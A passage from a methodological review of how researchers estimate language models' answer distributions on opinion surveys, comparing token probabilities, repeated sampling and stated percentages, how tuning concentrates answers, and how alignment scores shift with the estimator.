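The distance increased after each stage of OLMo-2's training, for which the developers published every intermediate model. It was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after instruction tuning, 0.411 after DPO, and 0.442 after a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check. Instruction tuning and DPO each added about 0.09, while the last stage added only 0.03. Repeating the experiment with a second random seed changed some of the other models' averages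 by about that much, but the order of the OLMo-2 stages stayed the same. Because each stage builds on the one before, the figures don't show what DPO would have done without instruction tuning first.

The base and tuned models in these comparisons received different prompts. The base models saw three worked examples first, because they don't reliably follow bare instructions, and those examples could have affected the spread of their answers. A further experiment kept the prompt the same and moved only the model's parameters, step by step, from the base version to the tuned one. For Qwen2.5, the distance rose from 0.20 to 0.46, compared with 0.20 to 0.54 with different prompts, so about three quarters of the increase remained. The average probability of the top answer rose from 0.59 to 0.85, and reached 0.95 when the parameters moved a quarter further in the same direction.

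Newer commercial models show the same tendency to varying degrees. In 200 requests for a random whole number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always returned 47, while GPT-5.4 returned 59 different numbers, the most common being 73, at 11 percent. GPT-5.4's average distance over the five tasks was 0.29, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o. The base versions of these models are not public, so outsiders cannot measure how much of the concentration came from tuning.

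These tasks provide limited evidence about opinions because the prompt states the distribution the answers should follow. They test whether a model can match its token probabilities to that distribution. A survey question doesn't state a distribution, and a model that fails these tasks could still give varied answers to a survey.

### Repeated answers on OpinionQA

Jang and colleagues also found concentrated answers on real survey questions. GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 50 completions for 57 percent of the pairs of question and simulated respondent, and gave one answer in more than 90 percent of completions for another 23 percent. The average entropy was 9 percent of its maximum.

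A real person would probably repeat an answer, so consistency in a simulated respondent isn't necessarily a fault. But the prompts described each respondent by only six traits (race, sex, age, education, income and party), and many people who share all six disagree. If the model always gives one answer for them, it loses the variation within that group, and its answers can differ only between groups.

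The combined answers of 100 simulated respondents per question were far from Pew's results, with an average total variation distance of 0.46. Drawing the simulated respondents' traits from the people who had answered each question didn't help, with a distance of 0.48. Asking GPT-4o to state the population's distribution reduced the distance to 0.22. Jang and colleagues note that Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto had already found in 2025 that stated distributions were more accurate than sampled answers on opinion questions.

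The OpinionQA experiment shows that a tuned model's survey answers are concentrated, but it included no base model for comparison. The experiments with stated targets show that tuning concentrates answers. Neither shows how much tuning changed the answers to the OpinionQA questions.

### Base and tuned models on opinion questions

*Emulate or Estimate?*, published in August 2026, fills much of this gap. Grief-Albert, Bo, Jiao and Anderson tested three pairs of base and post-trained models on 59 four-option questions about the economy from a 2019 Pew survey. They asked the questions both without describing the respondent and for six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants. Each model gave 100 free-text answers to every question and stated percentages directly. The table shows the average total variation distance from the human answers.

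| Model | Sampled answers, base | Sampled answers, post-trained | Stated percentages, base | Stated percentages, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base models' sampled answers were closer to people's in every pair and for every group, but the post-trained models' stated percentages were closer in two of the three pairs. The post-trained models were sampled at a temperature of 1.5, which should have favoured them by adding variety. Their answers were still 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' answers, measured by shared pairs of adjacent words.

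The base models' advantage probably doesn't come only from their flatter distributions, although an even split over the four options would have scored 0.271, about the same as they did. On the Wasserstein distance, where lower is better, the base models scored 0.415 to 0.457 and an even split 0.582. The base models also reproduced which groups differ most from each other, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.75 between their differences and the human ones, whereas an even split for every group would show no differences. Because the models never saw the options, a preference for the letter A can't have affected the answers.

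The post-trained models exaggerated the differences between groups about twofold, while the base models reduced them to about 70 percent of their true size. Sharpening can produce this exaggeration by itself. Suppose 55 percent of one group and 45 percent of another favour a policy, a difference of 10 percentage points. Raising the shares to the third power and rescaling them, as in the typicality example, gives about 65 percent and 35 percent, a difference of about 29 points. *Emulate or Estimate?* suggests another possible cause, that post-training gives the model a single assistant character, which then has to imitate every respondent. According to the study, its data can't separate this explanation from a simple loss of entropy.

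The prompts again differed. The base models continued an interview transcript, while the post-trained models followed an instruction to simulate a participant. On average, 13 to 21 percent of the base models' replies could not be matched to any option and were excluded. These differences could account for part of the gap in the table, but the gap is large, with the post-trained models' errors 50 to 74 percent higher.

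The study also measured first-token probabilities in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The base model was closer to people's answers than the post-trained one at every size, which matches the result from sampled answers. At 14 billion parameters, however, the base model's error rose almost to that of an even split across the options, possibly because of a stronger bias towards certain positions in the list. A researcher who prefers a base model for its wider distribution still has to check for letter and position bias, and for low total probability on the valid answers, which is more common without tuning.

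### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

When the token probabilities are concentrated on one answer, samples drawn at temperature 1 will be too. If RLHF has raised the probability of answer B from 0.40 to 0.93, about 93 in 100 single-letter completions will be B. Repeated sampling can't restore variation that training has removed, though it may seem more natural than reading probabilities because each completion resembles a respondent.

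Varying the prompt between completions can increase the spread. Jang and colleagues randomly changed the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the respondent's description. On OpinionQA, this reduced the distance between GPT-4o's answers and the Pew results from 0.46 to 0.36 with the same number of requests. Changing only spaces, punctuation and a prefix had almost no effect. Raising the temperature to 1.5 added only about a sixth as much entropy as varying the prompts.

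Shuffling options can flatten a distribution without making it more informative, as the adjusted responses of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues show. Here, shuffling seems to have made the distribution more informative as well. The correlation between the model's Democrat–Republican gaps and the real ones rose from 0.57 to 0.68, whereas flattening alone would have tended to erase the gaps. However, the result averages over many prompts and doesn't estimate what the model answers to any one of them.

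Developers could also change the training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of training data for these methods, describes several attempts to preserve variety. Spectrum Tuning trains a model on diverse valid outputs, and DivPO keeps rare but high-quality responses when selecting preference data. The paper presents them as ways to increase creative and stylistic variety, which wouldn't necessarily bring a model's survey answers closer to the human shares. Jang and colleagues propose, but did not test, rewards that score a group of answers together. When each answer is scored separately, a model always earns the most by repeating the best one, but a group reward could give a higher score to 40 B's in 100 answers than to 93.

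## How alignment scores change with the estimator

Most studies compare a model with a population using an alignment score, a single number for how close their opinion distributions are. The score depends on the estimator used for the model's distribution, so two researchers with different estimators can report different scores for the same model on the same questions. They may even rank several models in a different order.

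### OpinionQA's score

Santurkar and colleagues number the options of each question from 1 to $N$ and compute the 1-Wasserstein distance between the model's distribution and the human one. They divide it by $N-1$, the largest distance possible, subtract the result from 1, and average over the questions:

$$A = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W_1(D_m(q), D_H(q))}{N_q - 1}\right)$$

Here $Q$ is the set of questions, $D_m(q)$ and $D_H(q)$ are the model's and the people's distributions for question $q$, and $N_q$ is the number of answer options, excluding "Refused".

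OpinionQA uses Wasserstein distance because survey options usually have an order. Suppose everyone answers "A great deal" on a four-option scale. A model that always answers "A fair amount", the next option, gets an alignment score of 0.67, while one that always answers "Not at all", the last option, gets 0. Total variation distance ignores the order and is 1 for both models.

Some questions end with an option that doesn't fit the order of the others, such as "About the same". Santurkar and colleagues give this option the average of the other options' numbers. If the other options are numbered 1 and 2, it gets 1.5. The largest possible distance is then 1, but the published formula would divide by 2. Anyone who recomputes the score should state which divisor they used.

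A score of 0 is impossible on most questions, because it would require everyone surveyed to choose one end of the scale and the model to put all its probability on the other. In the four-option example, even a model that always chose D would score 0.37. The possible scores therefore cover a narrower range than 0 to 1, and a difference of a few hundredths is a larger share of that range.

The table gives scores for the four-option example at several settings. The last two columns are distances, so lower is better. The Jensen–Shannon divergence uses base-2 logarithms.

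| Model's answers | OpinionQA score | Total variation distance | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| $T = 0.5$ | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| $T = 1$ | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| $T = 1.5$ | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| $T = 2$ | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Each option equally likely | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

At temperature 1, the model scores 0.84, below the 0.87 of a baseline that gives every answer option equal probability. At temperature 2, with the same model, prompt and human answers, it scores 0.94. Changing only the temperature is therefore enough to move the model from below the baseline to above it. The model and the baseline score the same at a temperature of about 1.2.

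The choice of distance can also decide whether the model beats the uniform answerer. At temperature 1.5, the model beats it on OpinionQA's score but loses on the other two measures. The model misplaces more probability than the uniform answerer (0.25 against 0.20), but most of that probability is only one step from where it should be, while the uniform answerer's is two steps away on average. Some papers report the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which would change the 0.15 in the table to 0.38, so figures from different papers may not be comparable even when the measures have nearly the same name.

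A higher temperature doesn't always raise the alignment score. If 90 percent of people chose A, 8 percent B and 2 percent C, a model that always chose A would score 0.96, and one that chose uniformly at random would score 0.54. The effect of temperature on an average score therefore depends on how many questions divide people.

There is a limit to how much the estimator can matter. If $D_1$ and $D_2$ are two estimates for the same model and question, with scores $A_1$ and $A_2$, the triangle inequality gives

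$$|A_1 - A_2| \le \frac{W_1(D_1, D_2)}{N-1}$$

whatever the human answers are. In the example, the estimates at temperatures 1 and 2 are 0.105 apart after division by the three steps, and their scores differ by 0.098. A researcher can compute this bound without any human data.

In an example from the OpinionQA paper, Santurkar and colleagues prompted text-davinci-003 to answer as a Democrat how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. Its log-probabilities were −0.6 for "A great deal" and −0.8 for "A fair amount", or about 55 and 45 percent. Greedy decoding would choose "A great deal" every time. The distributions from these two methods are 0.15 apart on the scaled distance, so the score for this question could change by up to 0.15. By comparison, davinci and its tuned successors differed by at most 0.087 in average alignment with moderates. We can't tell from one question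 how an average over 1,498 would change, but if switching estimators moved most scores in the same direction, the change could be as large as the differences between models.

### A comparison on inference judgements

Lee and colleagues made an early direct comparison of the two methods in 2023, using natural language inference rather than opinion polling. In this task, a reader decides, for example, whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. People often disagree, and the ChaosNLI dataset has 100 human judgements for each item. Lee and colleagues took 100 items from each of its three parts and estimated nine models' distributions with both methods. Both used the same type of prompt, which asked for the number of an option.

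For eight of the nine models, the average distance from the human distribution changed by at most 0.018 between token probabilities and repeated sampling, and neither method consistently gave the smaller distance. The exception was Stable Vicuna, an open chat model with 13 billion parameters, whose distance was 0.328 with token probabilities and 0.504 with sampling. The distances are square roots of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so Stable Vicuna's divergences would be roughly 0.11 and 0.25.

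Stable Vicuna is level with text-davinci-003 when the estimate uses token probabilities, which give text-davinci-003 a distance of 0.330. With sampling, text-davinci-003's distance barely changes, to 0.334, but Stable Vicuna is by far the worst of the nine models. Unlike most of the others, Stable Vicuna was not trained on inference tasks during instruction tuning. It may often have started its replies with something other than a number, and the token-probability method, which looks only at the first token, leaves those replies out.

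Answer format mattered more than the estimator for several models. With sampling, the distance fell by 0.047 for OPT-IML-Max 30B, a tuned model from Meta, and rose by 0.036 for text-davinci-002 when the prompt asked for an option's name instead of its number.

After these tests, Lee and colleagues chose sampling for the Flan and OPT models, and token probabilities for OpenAI's models and Stable Vicuna. They report that text-davinci-003 matches people less well than Stable Vicuna on one part of ChaosNLI. Stable Vicuna's distance was 0.504 with sampling, so that ranking would probably have reversed if they had sampled both models.

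### Three estimates on survey questions

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked models to reproduce the answers of particular groups, such as Democrats or women. They compared three ways of getting a distribution from a model: reading its token probabilities, having it list 30 answers in one completion, and having it state the distribution directly. They treated token probabilities as the distribution that separate completions would come from, and did not draw such completions.

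The questions came from three datasets. Meister and colleagues drew 100 at random from 500 OpinionQA questions on which groups often disagree, and another 100 from international surveys assembled by Durmus and colleagues. For the third dataset, which was new, they asked 346 people to rate on a four-point scale how likely they were to read books from a pool of 235. One kind of prompt only told the model to answer as a given group, while the other also showed it that group's actual distributions on the five most similar questions. The table gives the total variation distance averaged over the three datasets and both kinds of prompt.

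| Model | Token probabilities | Token probabilities, temperature-scaled | List of 30 answers | Verbalized distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.296 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.469 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.273 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| Claude Haiku | – | – | 0.309 | 0.254 |
| Claude Opus | – | – | 0.325 | 0.226 |

A uniform answerer, which gives every option equal probability, scored 0.363. All three models with token probabilities did worse than this baseline by that method, and all five models did better than it when they wrote their distributions as percentages. The ranking of the three also reversed, with GPT-3.5 going from closest to people by token probabilities to furthest by written percentages, and GPT-4 going from last to first. A researcher who used only token probabilities would have concluded that GPT-3.5 represented people better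 than GPT-4.

Changing the temperature halved GPT-4's error, so a large part of that error came from putting too much probability on too few options. Changing it barely helped Llama 3, which must also have given too much probability to the wrong options or been too concentrated on some questions but not on others.

Meister and colleagues conclude that models can describe a distribution better than they can sample from it. The error is larger for the list than for the verbalized distribution, by 9 percent for GPT-3.5 and up to 44 percent for Claude Opus. Part of this difference comes from the length of the list. The paper reports that thirty draws from the human distribution itself would still differ from it by 0.115 on average. In the four-option example at temperature 2, using thirty independent draws would raise the average distance from 0.17 to about 0.21. An increase of that size would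 account for most of GPT-4's difference of 0.049, but less than half of Claude Opus's 0.099.

The comparison may also favour verbalized distributions because half of the prompts showed real distributions for similar questions. These examples probably help a model more when it has to write percentages than when it has to choose a letter.

Meister and colleagues also gave the task to crowd workers for two of the datasets. The workers' guesses about a group's answers had an average distance of 0.250, against 0.204 for GPT-4's percentages and 0.237 for its lists. The researchers consider this weak support for the models, because no one would base a survey on such guesses and people are known to be poor at predicting the opinions of the other political party.

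### Eight methods and 32 million answers

Ahnert and colleagues ran the largest comparison, generating 32 million simulated answers with their eight methods. Three of the four surveys asked about vote choice: a 2016 US study with 4,270 respondents and three options, a 2017 German study with 1,976 respondents and nine options, and a 2025 German study with 6,771 respondents and ten options. The fourth used seven Pew questions on social and cultural change, each with five ordered options, and had 500 respondents.

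Ahnert and colleagues averaged the predictions for individual respondents within groups, such as women or the residents of one state, and compared the averages with the groups' real answers. They used a regression to estimate how each method changed the distance between the two. The table compares each method with "restricted choice", in which the model writes one answer in a fixed format and the software allows only valid options. Negative numbers mean a closer match than restricted choice.

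| Method | US 2016 | Germany 2017 | Germany 2025 | Pew 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted choice (distance) | 0.368 | 0.331 | 0.235 | 0.070 |
| First-token probabilities | −0.004 | +0.360 | +0.611 | −0.008 |
| First token, restricted vocabulary | −0.003 | +0.302 | +0.251 | −0.001 |
| Token probabilities after a fixed opening | −0.044 | +0.026 | +0.178 | 0.000 |
| Written reasoning, then a choice | −0.004 | −0.065 | −0.011 | −0.008 |
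| Free reply, classified as one option | −0.015 | −0.092 | +0.008 | +0.003 |
| Free reply, classified as a distribution | −0.030 | −0.117 | −0.004 | +0.007 |
| Verbalized distribution | −0.048 | −0.108 | −0.012 | +0.005 |

The first three columns are total variation distances and the last is a Wasserstein distance, so values in the last column can't be compared with the others. Because the regression includes interactions between method, model and option format, if it uses the usual coding, the figures describe the reference case (Llama 3.1 8B with the options written out in their original order), not an average over the ten models.

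First-token probabilities did far worse than restricted choice on both German surveys and about as well on the US and Pew surveys. On the 2025 German survey, the two figures add up to a distance of 0.846, close to the maximum of 1. The verbalized distribution did significantly better than restricted choice on the three election surveys and slightly but significantly worse on the Pew questions.

Poor readings probably explain much of the German result. Adding the opening "My answer is" before reading the probabilities cut the disadvantage from 0.360 to 0.026 in 2017 and from 0.611 to 0.178 in 2025. The opening can change the model's preferences, but three words seem unlikely to have changed its view of German voters so much. More likely, without the opening, the first token often gave little information about the party.

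The prompts also changed with the method. For token probabilities and restricted choice, they asked for only "the most probable answer option". A model that followed this instruction would put all its probability on one party even if it estimated that the respondent was 55% likely to choose that party and 45% likely to choose another. For the verbalized distribution, the prompt asked for a probability for every option. In the German prompts in the appendix, the answer instruction is in English for the token-based methods and in German for the others. Because the wording and output format changed along with the estimator, the table doesn't isolate the estimator's effect.

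Token probabilities do much better on distance correlation, which Ahnert and colleagues also computed. This score is 1 when the differences between groups in the simulated data follow the same pattern as in the real data. For the 2025 German survey, it was 0.927 with restricted choice and 0.865 with first-token probabilities. The token-based shares were badly wrong, but the simulated groups still differed from one another in much the same way as the real ones. Restricting the vocabulary reduced the error in the shares but lowered the distance correlation to 0.671.

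The choice of method also affected predictions for individuals. Ahnert and colleagues scored these predictions with macro-averaged F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives every option equal weight. In the German surveys, the scores varied by more than 0.35, even among the set-ups that beat a random reshuffling of the human answers.

Ahnert and colleagues recommend against token probabilities and suggest trying restricted formats first. Their results for the German surveys and for individual predictions support this advice better than their results for group distributions across all four surveys. In a regression that pooled the surveys, restricted choice matched group distributions significantly worse than first-token probabilities did, and only the verbalized distribution matched them significantly better. Ahnert and colleagues limit their findings to simulating respondents. They did not test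 whether the same methods work best for studying a model's own leanings, which was the purpose of OpinionQA.

### Studies that mix estimators

Some studies use token probabilities for the models that provide them and sampling for the rest. Differences between the models' alignment scores may then come partly from the use of different estimators.

| Study | Token probabilities | Repeated sampling | Possible effect on the comparison |
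|---|---|---|---|
| Samway and colleagues (2026) | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemma 3, Mistral models, Qwen 3 (10 completions each) | Sampling noise increases distances for the second group only |
| Nguyen and colleagues (2025) | 25 open models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Gemini, Claude 3, Mistral-Large, GPT-5 | Evenly split statements look more settled in the second group |
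| Lee and colleagues (2023) | OpenAI models, Stable Vicuna | Flan and OPT models | Stable Vicuna's distance is 0.328 instead of about 0.50 |

The effect of mixing the two estimators depends on the statistic. Samway and colleagues mainly report average ratings. An average of 10 draws is too high as often as it is too low, so the errors largely cancel over many scenarios. They also report the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a model's ratings and its written answers. If they had computed it for each scenario, noise would have raised it for the sampled models. The noise doesn't seem to have dominated, because the two models with the closest agreement were Qwen 2.5, which they read from token probabilities, and Qwen 3, which they sampled. But the errors don't cancel on a score like OpinionQA's, and in the four-option example, using 10 completions lowered the score of a perfect match by about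 0.10.

Nguyen and colleagues measure how far a simulated population is from an even split with a consensus score of $2|p - 0.5|$, where $p$ is the share that agrees. If a model's true $p$ is 0.5, its score is 0 and sampling noise can only raise it. Estimates from 10 completions would average 0.25, and those from 100 would average 0.08. This could reduce a sampled model's correlation with people. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, both sampled, were among the five models with no significant correlation. The other three were open models with exact token probabilities, so a correlation near zero can occur without sampling noise.

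Drawing more completions would remove the sampling noise but not the other differences between the two estimates. Sampling records what a model writes after an opening such as "Sure", and it reflects the temperature, while first-token probabilities may do neither.

The simplest solution is to use one estimator for every model in the main comparison. *When Synthetic Users Fail* gave two Claude models and two Llama models the same prompts through one interface and read all the replies with the same program. It asked once for a single answer and once for a probability for each option. If a study has already collected token probabilities for some models and sampled answers for others, the researcher can at least equalise the sampling noise. For each model with token probabilities, the researcher draws 10 simulated answers per question from those probabilities and scores the counts. Repeating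 this many times shows what the model would have scored with 10 completions, provided that its first token determines its answer.

### Which estimator to use

Researchers who defend token probabilities usually want to measure the model itself, with fixed answer options. Nguyen and colleagues used token probabilities at temperature 1 to evaluate each model in its default mode. They designed prompts to make the answer begin with "yes" or "no", and they acknowledge that no theory guarantees that a model's confidence will match the share of people who agree. Johnson defends scoring fixed answers on similar grounds, since a benchmark that uses only the model's first output discards the rest of the distribution. The best evidence for this position comes from Jian and colleagues, who found that token probabilities closely matched sampled answers when the prompt forced the model to answer with a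 letter.

Lee and colleagues suggest that models with more than 100 billion parameters may not need repeated sampling. Their evidence is weak because it comes from one model, text-davinci-003, whose distance was 0.330 with token probabilities and 0.334 with sampling, and several much smaller models showed differences almost as small. Whether a model starts its reply with an answer option probably matters more than its size.

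The case against token probabilities is strongest when the answer has several tokens or comes later in the reply. Ahnert and colleagues' German results show how large the error can be, and the mismatches Wang and colleagues measured give a reason for it. A researcher who wants to know what users will read should count written answers, unless a check has shown that token probabilities agree with them.

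*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* rejects both token probabilities and repeated single choices for its 300 airports. Its practical reasons are sound, but its numerical comparison can't show which method is more accurate, because it measures each method's divergence from the verbalized distribution, which scores zero by definition.

Meister and colleagues object instead that token probabilities have "systematically underestimated" how well models match groups of people. Jang and colleagues support this with newer evidence from OpinionQA. The percentages that models stated were about half as far from the Pew results as pooled single answers were. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* uses verbalized distributions because of Meister and colleagues' result.

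Token probabilities underestimate alignment if the score is supposed to measure how well a model can describe public opinion. They can be exactly right if it is supposed to measure how the model itself answers, and in that case the verbalized distribution produces too high a score. For example, a model that answers every user that the economy matters more than democracy is not representative, even if it can also describe the public as divided. Using "alignment" for both measures makes the disagreement look larger than it is.

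People who simulate surveys face a harder choice because they want both accurate shares and individual respondents' answers. Meister and colleagues suggest having the model write the percentages and using ordinary software to draw answers from them. This gives the right amount of variation for one question. But if the software draws the answers to each question independently, it loses the relationships between questions within a group, such as the tendency of people who favour gun control to favour environmental regulation too. Studying those relationships requires a method that keeps each simulated person's answers together.

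Studies also use the term "verbalized distribution" for different quantities. *Emulate or Estimate?* asks for whole-number percentages of a demographic group and states that the general population is not the target. Ahnert and colleagues ask for the probabilities of one described person's answers, then average over people. The first prompt elicits an estimate of variation within a group, while the second elicits uncertainty about an individual.

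### What a study should report

Ahnert and colleagues observe that papers often describe their way of obtaining answers poorly or not at all. To make an alignment score reproducible, a study should report:

- **The model.** The exact version, the provider and the dates of the runs. Samway and colleagues list all of these, along with the numerical precision, which differed between providers of the same model.
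- **The prompt.** The full text, including any description of a respondent, the option labels, and the order or orders of the options. For a verbalized distribution, the text shows whether the model had to describe a group or one person.
- **The estimator for each model.** If it differs between models, the study should say so next to the scores as well as in the methods section.
- **Details of token probabilities.** The position of the token, the tokens that count for each option, the treatment of options missing from the returned list, and whether the interface computes the values before or after temperature. The valid mass should appear for each question.
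- **Details of sampling.** The number of completions, the temperature, top-p, top-k and maximum length, the method of classifying replies and its error rate, and the numbers of refusals and unreadable answers.
- **The score.** The exact formula, including the divisor, any square root and the base of the logarithm, and the treatment of refusals and of options outside the scale. The human side needs the same care, with the number of respondents and any survey weights.
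- **Points of comparison.** The scores of a uniform answerer and of one that always gives people's most common answer, and the noise floor if the study uses sampling. A score of 0.84 looks good until the reader learns that a uniform answerer gets 0.87.

The most useful addition is a file with the model's distribution for every question before renormalisation, or the counts if the study used sampling. With that file and the human data, other researchers can compute a different score or compare the estimates with their own, even after the company withdraws the model.
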